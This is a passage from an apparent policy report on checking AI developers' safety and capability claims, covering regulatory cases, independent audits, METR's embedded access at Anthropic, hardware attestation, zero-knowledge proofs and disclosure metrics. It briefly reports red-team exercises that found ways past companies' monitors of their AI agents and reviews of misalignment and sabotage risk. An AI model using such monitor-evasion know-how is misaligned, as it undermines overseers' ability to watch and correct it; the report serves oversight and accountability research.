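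Settled cases are a poor guide to how common false claims are. Regulators choose which companies to pursue, and presumably prefer those whose claims are easy to disprove. Six settled cases could come from an industry with ten false claims or ten thousand. The products in these cases are also narrow. A regulator can compare the accuracy of an AI-text detector with what its advertisement claims, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a general chatbot is safe.

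The cases are also slow. IntelliVision began making its claims in late 2018, and the FTC acted in December 2024. Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 to June 2024, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025, more than a year after the claims ended. Leading AI developers replace their models much faster than that, so a ruling would often concern a product no longer in use.

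All six companies settled, so no trial tested the regulators' figures. A company may settle because the allegations are true or because fighting them would cost more than the penalty. Consent orders are therefore more useful for preventing further false claims than for establishing the facts. The FTC lists no payment by Workado for its original claim, but the company must keep its evidence and report to the FTC for several years. Each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

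### Whether liability discourages candour

Tern's maker could call Tern "a caring companion for your pharmacy", which is probably puffery and needs no evidence. It could publish that Tern refused 97 of 100 requests for ways around a prescription, an objective claim that the company must be able to support and that a lawyer could compare with its internal tests. Or it could publish nothing about refusals. Only the refusal figure would help a pharmacy, but publishing it carries the greatest legal risk.

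The investor rulings strengthen that incentive, because usually only specific statements about the present can support a suit. Ferguson's approach to the word "bias" weakens it by making an undefined claim harder to defend. But his approach applies only to companies that make a claim, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against making one.

The rules also differ on honest mistakes. Investors must usually show that a company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and California's SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The FTC's test has no such exception. An honest company can make errors like Anthropic's mistaken statement about its training on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and a developer that fears punishment for them may publish less or correct them more quietly. The FTC can choose not to sue, but a company can't rely on that.

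The penalties in the settled cases are too small to explain much of the largest developers' silence. Delphia's $225,000 penalty would be trivial to a company with billions in revenue. Copyright claims are a more plausible reason for vagueness about training data, because the damages can be far larger. For a start-up, though, even the cost of answering an investigation could outweigh the benefit of publishing a detailed test result.

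Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of the July incidents, including facts that a plaintiff could use against them, which is some evidence that liability doesn't always prevent candour. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had responded to the attack before OpenAI got in touch. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence, since at least two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until it told them. But those organisations might still have found traces later, whereas outsiders can't find traces of a bad test result that only the company has seen. For such results, liability for false statements probably works best together with a duty to publish specific figures. A developer then can't avoid the risk of liability by staying silent, and the easiest way to reduce it is to make sure the figures are right.

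## What auditors and hardware checks can confirm from inside

An auditor with access to a company's records could check a claim while people still use the product, whereas a regulator often obtains those records only years after customers relied on a false claim. If Tern's maker gave an auditor access, she could search the training files for customer conversations, repeat the refusal test on the compressed copy that pharmacies actually use, and ask whether a pharmacist still reads the flagged conversations. These checks require permission more than technical skill, and until recently AI developers rarely gave outsiders that permission.

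### What outside testers miss

OpenAI acknowledged in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4 that outside testing was not yet enough to reliably judge the model's riskiest abilities. The testers, whose group later became METR, still needed to examine the final version and fine-tune the model themselves.

Access had improved for only a few testers by December 2025. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them or describing their methods. Companies also often updated their systems without letting testers assess the new version.

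An auditor with more access can switch off the safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can answer. She can also compare records of computing use with the projects the company has disclosed. If its chips ran for 10 million hours last quarter and the listed projects account for 8 million, the company may have trained a model it hasn't mentioned, or it may just keep poor records.

Internal records can also show that a safeguard was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that a customer testing the public service would probably never have noticed. Anthropic also had a Claude model review part of its risk assessment. The model's criticisms, which Anthropic called fair, were that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, and that Anthropic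 had redacted an informative incident in full. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but nobody could have learned these facts by prompting Claude.

Monitoring is another safeguard that customers can't see. METR's *Updates* lists two attempts to defeat the systems that companies use to watch their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Either company could truthfully have said "we monitor our agents" without readers learning that someone could get past the monitors.

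Interviews and internal drafts help an auditor find out whether staff follow the written procedures. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR interviewed key employees and received written answers to its questions. It also got a draft critique by an internal team that tests the company's safety arguments. Such a critique may be more useful than the finished report, because that team knows where the evidence is weak.

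### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Access | What auditors can confirm | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability; policies and documents show no glaring conflict | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; secret training runs; any deliberate concealment |
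| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; samples of training logs and data, incident records, interviews, versions without safeguards | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure; customers get the audited model | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data and relevant decisions | The company has no undisclosed major training run | Fraud that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised chips |
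| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several audit teams | The company is not hiding even fairly small training runs or versions without safeguards | Completely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at the second level could confirm that Tern refused 97 of 100 requests. But she would see only samples of the training data, so she would struggle to confirm that it contained no customer conversations. If the conversations were in one of 200 folders and she opened 20 at random, she would have a 10% chance of finding them.

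At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company isn't deceiving them, so a clean result is good evidence against carelessness but not against fraud. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. They thought that the second level would be ready by mid-2026, but that the third and fourth would take until 2027 even with heavy investment.

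An accurate audit of one model can also give a wrong picture of the company. A developer may protect its best-known model well while its staff use a more capable one with fewer restrictions, or it may relax a filter a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and findings to expire when the underlying facts change.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR, and would benefit if more companies commissioned audits. But they admit that a first-level engagement, the cheapest kind, would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries.

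### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

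Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when a risk assessment needs it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

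METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, its only remedy is to object in public, without revealing the missing text. That could work if journalists and regulators pay attention to the objections, but it would work less well if every report contained one.

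These terms are new. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions with evaluators.

The terms don't apply to every evaluator, either. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

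- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.
- METR is in the third, which has similar publication rights and far more access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. However competent SecureBio's staff are, a favourable review from them would be weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review.

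In September, OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and said the evaluators should have "editorial independence". It told Reuters that it does not seek the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But Reuters also saw an existing contract between an AI company and an evaluator that forbids publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The pledge will have little effect if "confidential" covers most of what an evaluator finds.

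### What METR has published

None of the reports METR published up to 5 November came from the new arrangement. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed only Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

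Two further reports followed on 5 November. METR had received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. METR warned that progress on less clearly defined work might not have accelerated as much. It was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was the main cause.

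Outsiders can't retrace that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that the work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

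McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but secrecy would also help a company protect its lead. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. They do know that METR saw unpublished evidence, whereas for most system cards they don't know whether any outside reviewer did.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based this objection on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, so no customer could have raised it with any confidence.

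An earlier exercise suggests that redactions need not be so heavy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. However, that report covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies would misbehave, and research speed is probably a more valuable trade secret.

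### Who pays the auditor

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. Companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but any evaluator of private systems depends on the company for access. If Anthropic ends the arrangement, METR can't study its internal models, so METR has some reason to avoid a serious dispute.

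Anthropic's other main partner is the consultancy Accenture, which it is paying to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and that work could become harder to sell if its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe.

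Financial auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. In response, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. These changes reduced the conflict but didn't remove it, because companies still pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

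Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

Financial auditors also have rules for when a company may count a sale as revenue. AI evaluators have no such rules for "adequate safeguards" or "low risk", so two competent teams could examine the same model and disagree. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

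Qualified people may be harder to find than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough for roughly 70 second-level audits at $1 million each if it spent the money on nothing else. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But few people know both how to test leading models and how to audit an organisation, and the companies compete for people who can test models. One measure discussed in the October negotiations would reduce leaks by barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, but it would also worsen the shortage.

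Leaks are a concern. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR uses six confidentiality levels to limit what its own staff can see, and its embedded team at Anthropic is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

### Promises and proposed laws

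Anthropic and OpenAI were among the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable. A company could therefore hire an evaluator for two weeks, keep the right to block the report, and still claim to have honoured the pledge.

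Two California bills would go further. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could use certification as a defence in some injury lawsuits. The defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have to supervise certifiers closely.

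### Attestation from trusted hardware

An attestation is a signed, machine-generated statement that a particular program or model ran on particular hardware. It could let an auditor confirm a test score without seeing the model, and without showing the developer the questions. Suppose an auditor wants to test Tern on 1,000 secret questions:

1. She and Tern's maker agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
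2. The maker loads the program and the encrypted model into a protected part of a chip, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
3. The chip calculates a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program or the model.
4. The auditor sends a random number, so that the maker can't reuse an old result. After checking that the right program is running, she sends the encrypted questions.
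5. The program runs the test and reports that Tern answered 940 questions correctly.
6. The chip signs the score, the hash and the random number with a secret key from its manufacturer, and the auditor checks the signature.

The model runs at nearly its usual speed because the chip adds only encryption and a signature to the normal calculation. If the pharmacies' servers produced attestations with the same hash, the auditor could also confirm that customers get the model she tested. Outsiders who see only a service's answers can only estimate whether it runs the tested model.

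The weakness of hardware attestation is that everyone must trust the chip. Its manufacturer could have made a mistake, and the company under audit, which has physical access to the chip, might extract the key and sign false results. Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation only at their fourth level, along with destructive testing of sample chips to look for tampering.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

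A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. Tern's maker first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's exact parameters without revealing them. The auditor then sends her questions. The maker runs the model on them and produces a proof that the results came from the committed model, which the auditor checks on her own computer. Because the commitment came first, the maker can't train the model on the questions and present the retrained model as the original. But the maker sees the questions, so the auditor will need new ones next time.

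The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proof requires. Liang, Guo and colleagues needed 131 seconds to prove how well their largest model predicted a text. At that rate, 1,000 separate proofs would take about 36 hours, which is tolerable for an occasional audit but not for every customer's request. Testing refusals would take more work, because the model writes its answers one token at a time and somebody must then grade them. If another AI model does the grading, the maker would have to prove that calculation too.

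Both methods can establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of questions, but not that the questions were good. If the auditor's harmful requests all contained phrases such as "without getting caught", Tern could provably score 97% and still help with harmful requests that left those phrases out. The maker could also have tested ten versions and submitted the best one. No proof or chip can confirm that a pharmacist reads the flagged conversations within a day, so the auditor would have to check that with the pharmacist.

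## How to put numbers on the gap

An auditor can confirm one claim at a time, but a pharmacy choosing between two chatbots has to compare whole system cards. Five measures can help:

- coverage = required items disclosed / items required
- testability = claims with enough detail to rerun / claims made
- hold rate = retested claims that came within a tolerance fixed in advance / claims retested
- signed gap = claimed value − measured value
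- correction delay = date of the published correction − date the developer learned of the error

Some earlier results fit these definitions. The transparency index mostly measures coverage, and Moshood and colleagues' count of 29 testable claims out of 56 gives a testability of 0.52. The fingerprint tests on resellers measured the hold rate of one claim, the model's name. The silent revision rate is separate because it compares two versions of a document.

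### One system card, worked through

Suppose a rule requires a pharmacy chatbot's card to cover 60 items. Tern's new card discloses 40 of them and makes one claim about each, so its coverage is 40/60, or 0.67.

Of those 40 claims, 30 include enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test, which gives a testability of 0.75. This figure depends on what counts as enough detail. Wan and colleagues found that earlier editions of their index had no clear standard, so in 2025 they began to require published code and prompts. A looser standard would give Tern a higher figure for the same card.

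A laboratory picks 20 of the 30 testable claims at random and retests them, and 14 hold, a rate of 0.70. Before it sees the results, it has to set a tolerance for how far a retest can differ from the claimed figure, and that tolerance must allow for chance. If a model's true accuracy is 92% and two testers each ask it 500 different questions, their results will differ by more than one percentage point about half the time. A tolerance of one point would therefore fail many honest claims.

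Twenty claims are also a small sample. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a rate *p* based on *n* claims, with *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85. Zhu uses the same formula for the silent revision rate because the simpler textbook formula is unreliable for small samples. If all 20 claims had held, the textbook formula would have given an interval of zero width, whereas Wilson's would have given 0.84 to 1.

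The interval treats the 20 claims as a sample from a very large number of similar ones, so it describes how reliable the company's claims are in general. The limits are tighter for this card alone. Six of its 30 testable claims have already failed, so at most 24 (0.80) can be true.

One of the failed claims was that Tern answers 92% of questions about doses correctly. The company and the laboratory each used 500 questions, and the laboratory measured 84%. The signed gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A positive gap means the company overstated Tern's accuracy. On a test of dangerous abilities, a negative gap would make the system look safer than it is.

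The company corrects two of the six failed claims, after 12 and 30 days, and has not corrected the other four after 180 days. The average delay for the corrected claims is 21 days, which sounds prompt but leaves out the four uncorrected claims, which matter most. Reporting that the company corrected two of six errors within 180 days would be more accurate. Outsiders also rarely know when a developer noticed an error. OpenAI's 19-day delay for Astra's HealthBench scores, for example, is counted from publication.

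### Why one total misleads

Combining the first three measures into one score makes the ranking depend on the weights. With equal weights, Tern scores 0.71 and a rival with a coverage of 0.95, a testability of 0.60 and a hold rate of 0.50 scores 0.68. If coverage counts double, the rival scores 0.75 and Tern scores 0.70. Neither weighting is wrong, but most readers will never notice that one was chosen.

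A total also treats all errors alike. Six small errors about response times would give Tern a hold rate of 0.70. A chatbot whose only false claim was that it recognises overdoses would get 0.95, but a pharmacy should be much more worried about the second chatbot.

Companies that claim very little can look the most accurate. Suppose an outsider retests every testable claim made by two invented companies, Heron and Wren.

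| | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Items required | 60 | 60 |
| Items disclosed | 50 | 6 |
| Claims testable and retested | 40 | 5 |
| Claims that hold | 32 | 5 |
| Hold rate (95% interval) | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.90) | 1.00 (0.57 to 1.00) |
| Confirmed claims as a share of required items | 0.53 | 0.08 |

Wren has the perfect hold rate, but its customers have only five confirmed facts, while Heron's have 32. The intervals for the two hold rates overlap so much that Wren may not be the more careful company. But Heron also published eight false claims, and anyone who relied on one before the retest might have been better off with no claim at all, as with Wren. Readers need the counts of both confirmed and false claims, since a single number would leave one out.

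### Choosing which claims to retest

Outsiders rarely retest a random sample of a developer's claims. Researchers tend to choose tests that are cheap to run, which could make the developer look more reliable than it is. Critics look for claims that seem doubtful, as Stein-Perlman did deliberately, and this could make the developer look less reliable than it is.

A random draw avoids both problems, but a purely random sample might miss the few claims that could get someone killed. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) shows how to check a larger share of the important items without distorting the overall rate. It estimates how many of 26,279 passages about AI in US company filings described AI that the company was already using. A language model labelled all the passages, and a human annotator checked 1,000 of them. Of these, 200 came from a pilot that deliberately included many passages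 the model had probably missed, so each counts as only one passage in the estimate. Karasan drew the other 800 at random from 150 groups, with a known chance of selection for each passage, so a passage with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 passages.

The same method would work for a system card. The laboratory could have sorted Tern's claims by how much harm each could cause if false, then retested every testable claim in the most serious group and a random sample from the others.

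| Harm if the claim is false | Required | Disclosed | Testable | Retested | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Lost money or privacy | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Inconvenience | 30 | 20 | 15 | 7 | 6 |

Again, 14 of the 20 retested claims hold. Each retested claim about inconvenience represents 15/7, or about 2.1, claims on the card, and each one about money or privacy represents 9/7, or about 1.3. The estimated share of all the card's claims that hold is therefore (2 + 6 × 9/7 + 6 × 15/7) / 30, or about 0.75.

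The rows for the three groups are more useful to a pharmacy than the overall figure of 0.75. Coverage and testability are the same in every group, but four of the six claims about serious injury failed. A laboratory that had retested only the claims about inconvenience, which are probably the cheapest to check, would have reported a hold rate of 0.86.

The best way to report the gap is therefore a profile like this table, with the size of each numerical gap and the status of each correction beside the failed claims. Groups of claims with more serious consequences get more retesting, and the report doesn't need a common scale for failures as different as a slow reply and an overdose. Someone other than the developer should sort the claims, because the developer would benefit from putting its weakest ones in the bottom row.

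Random selection can't correct a badly run retest. Karasan's confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for the annotator's mistakes, and an AI-assisted review changed some annotations in 68 of the first 200 passages. The interval around a hold rate is likewise best read as the minimum uncertainty.

### Indices of AI-washing in company reports

Researchers in finance and accounting have measured a related gap at thousands of listed companies by comparing how much a company talks about AI with evidence of what it does, such as hiring. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, used US companies' earnings call transcripts and their employees' résumés. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, used annual reports, and Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied companies listed in China.

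| Index | Talk | Action | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Plans on earnings calls to develop AI in-house | Staff who work on AI | Later AI patents; share prices |
| Ju | AI terms in descriptions of past and current investment | Share of staff with AI skills, or share of patents about AI | Lawsuits; share prices; analysts' forecasts |
| Wen and Guo | AI keywords in reports, multiplied by an AI model's rating of exaggeration in slides | Patents, AI assets on the balance sheet, pay of key technical staff | Share prices; sales by long-term investors |

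Li studied 721 companies outside the technology sector. Those that talked more about AI also tended to employ more AI staff, mostly because large, rich companies do both. But when a company started talking about AI more, its AI staff did not grow afterwards. Li counted 246 cases in which a company announced plans and then hired no AI staff in the next two years.

Ju ranks each company against its competitors from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest) for AI talk and for AI-skilled staff, then subtracts the staff rank from the talk rank. A company with a 9 for talk and a 3 for staff scores 6, which suggests AI-washing. A company with a 3 for talk and a 9 for staff scores −6, which Ju calls AI hushing. Ju also describes an earlier measure by Barrios and colleagues that flags only companies in the top third for talk and the bottom third for staff, so it can't distinguish a company that hides its work from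 one whose talk and staff match. Wren might be hushing in this sense if it had run all 60 tests and published six.

However, if every company in an industry doubled its claims without hiring anyone, their ranks would stay the same, so the index would show no increase in AI-washing.

Ju tested the score against lawsuits that accused companies of AI-washing. Among the sued companies with positive scores, 87% were in the highest fifth, compared with the 20% expected if the score were unrelated to the lawsuits. That is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out sued companies with scores of zero or below, and the suits are only allegations. Lawyers may also choose targets because they notice the same mismatch between talk and staff, in which case the lawsuits aren't independent evidence.

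Li, Ju, and Wen and Guo all report that talk has little or no relation to action once they control for other differences between companies. Measures that were mostly noise would produce the same result. Li has the best answer to this objection. AI staffing predicted later patents, and one standard deviation more AI talk raised a company's share price by about 0.2% over three days, so both measures seem to capture something real. In the longer run, the gain from talk reversed, while companies with more AI staff did better.

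Wen and Guo's measure of action is harder to interpret. They combine its three parts by principal component analysis, which sets the weights to capture as much as possible of the variation the parts share. Those weights are less arbitrary than ones a researcher picks by hand, but they don't show which part is the best sign of real AI work. If companies with many patents also put more AI spending on their balance sheets, patents and spending could both get large weights even if neither had led to anything useful.

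Different definitions can also lead to conflicting conclusions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), a summary of research on US annual reports, reports that companies with a larger share of AI-skilled staff were significantly more likely to disclose information about AI. Ju found almost no relation between AI staff and disclosure. One likely reason is that Ju counted only past and current investment, while the other study counted AI discussions more broadly, including those about risks and plans.

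Counting keywords is worse than either. In a human check reported in *What Corporate AI Text Measures*, only 49.3% of the documents found by keyword contained a substantiated claim about the company's own AI. A fuller classification raised this to 94.0%. Many of the false hits in earlier years were unrelated acronyms, and most of the later ones were discussions of other organisations' AI.

Karasan found that the share of AI passages describing current use fell from 25.76% in 2017–2022 to 13.45% in 2023–2025. The share fell because passages about current use increased 3.3-fold per 100 filings, while AI passages of all kinds increased 6.3-fold. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements. The falling share isn't evidence of false claims, because an honest warning about the risks of AI counts as a passage that doesn't describe use.

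None of these indices would work well for a leading AI developer. OpenAI would rank near the top for both AI talk and AI staff, so its score would be close to zero however inaccurate its safety claims were. A safety version of these indices could compare a developer's talk about safety with the share of its staff who work on it. But a large safety team would not show that any particular claim was true, so the claims would still need retesting.

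### When developers aim for the score

Each of these measures becomes less informative once companies try to do well on it. A developer can raise its coverage with disclosures that contain almost nothing. The stricter rules that Wan and colleagues adopted in 2025 reduce this problem but may have a loophole. A company generally gets the point for a fact that a contract forbids it to disclose, if it is clear about the contract. This is fair to a company that can't get better terms from its supplier, but another company could ask for a secrecy clause and still get the point.

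The hold rate is even easier to raise. If Tern's maker measured an accuracy of 92%, it could claim "at least 80%", which would almost certainly hold up in a retest. The signed gap would then be about −12 points, so publishing it alongside the hold rate would expose the tactic. The company could also split one safe claim about response times into 11, one for each region it serves. If the laboratory retested them all, the ten extra true claims would raise the hold rate from 14/20 to 24/30, or 0.80, without fixing any errors. Having someone else write the list of required items prevents this splitting, because the developer can't choose what counts as one claim.

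A developer could make its correction delay appear shorter by putting off admitting that it knows about an error. Measuring the delay from when an outsider reports the error would help, though not for errors that only the developer can see. Similarly, Zhu warns that a developer required to list its changes could mark every edit without flagging the important ones.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that sophisticated companies use cautious language in official filings and make bolder claims in slides and videos, because most monitoring tools analyze only text. An AI developer could do the same with a careful system card and an exaggerated launch video. Marketing claims should therefore be eligible for retesting too.

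Random retesting is harder to game, as long as the tester draws the claims after publication, because a developer that wants to be safe then has to check every claim instead of only those it knows will be tested. If three of a card's 30 testable claims are false and the tester picks ten at random, the chance of catching at least one false claim is 72%.

Index makers can also respond by changing the items, but then they can no longer compare one year with the next, as happened with the transparency index in 2025. They could preserve most of the comparison by scoring the same companies on both the old and new lists in the year of the change. That takes more work, but it would show how much of a fall in scores came from changes at the companies and how much from stricter questions.
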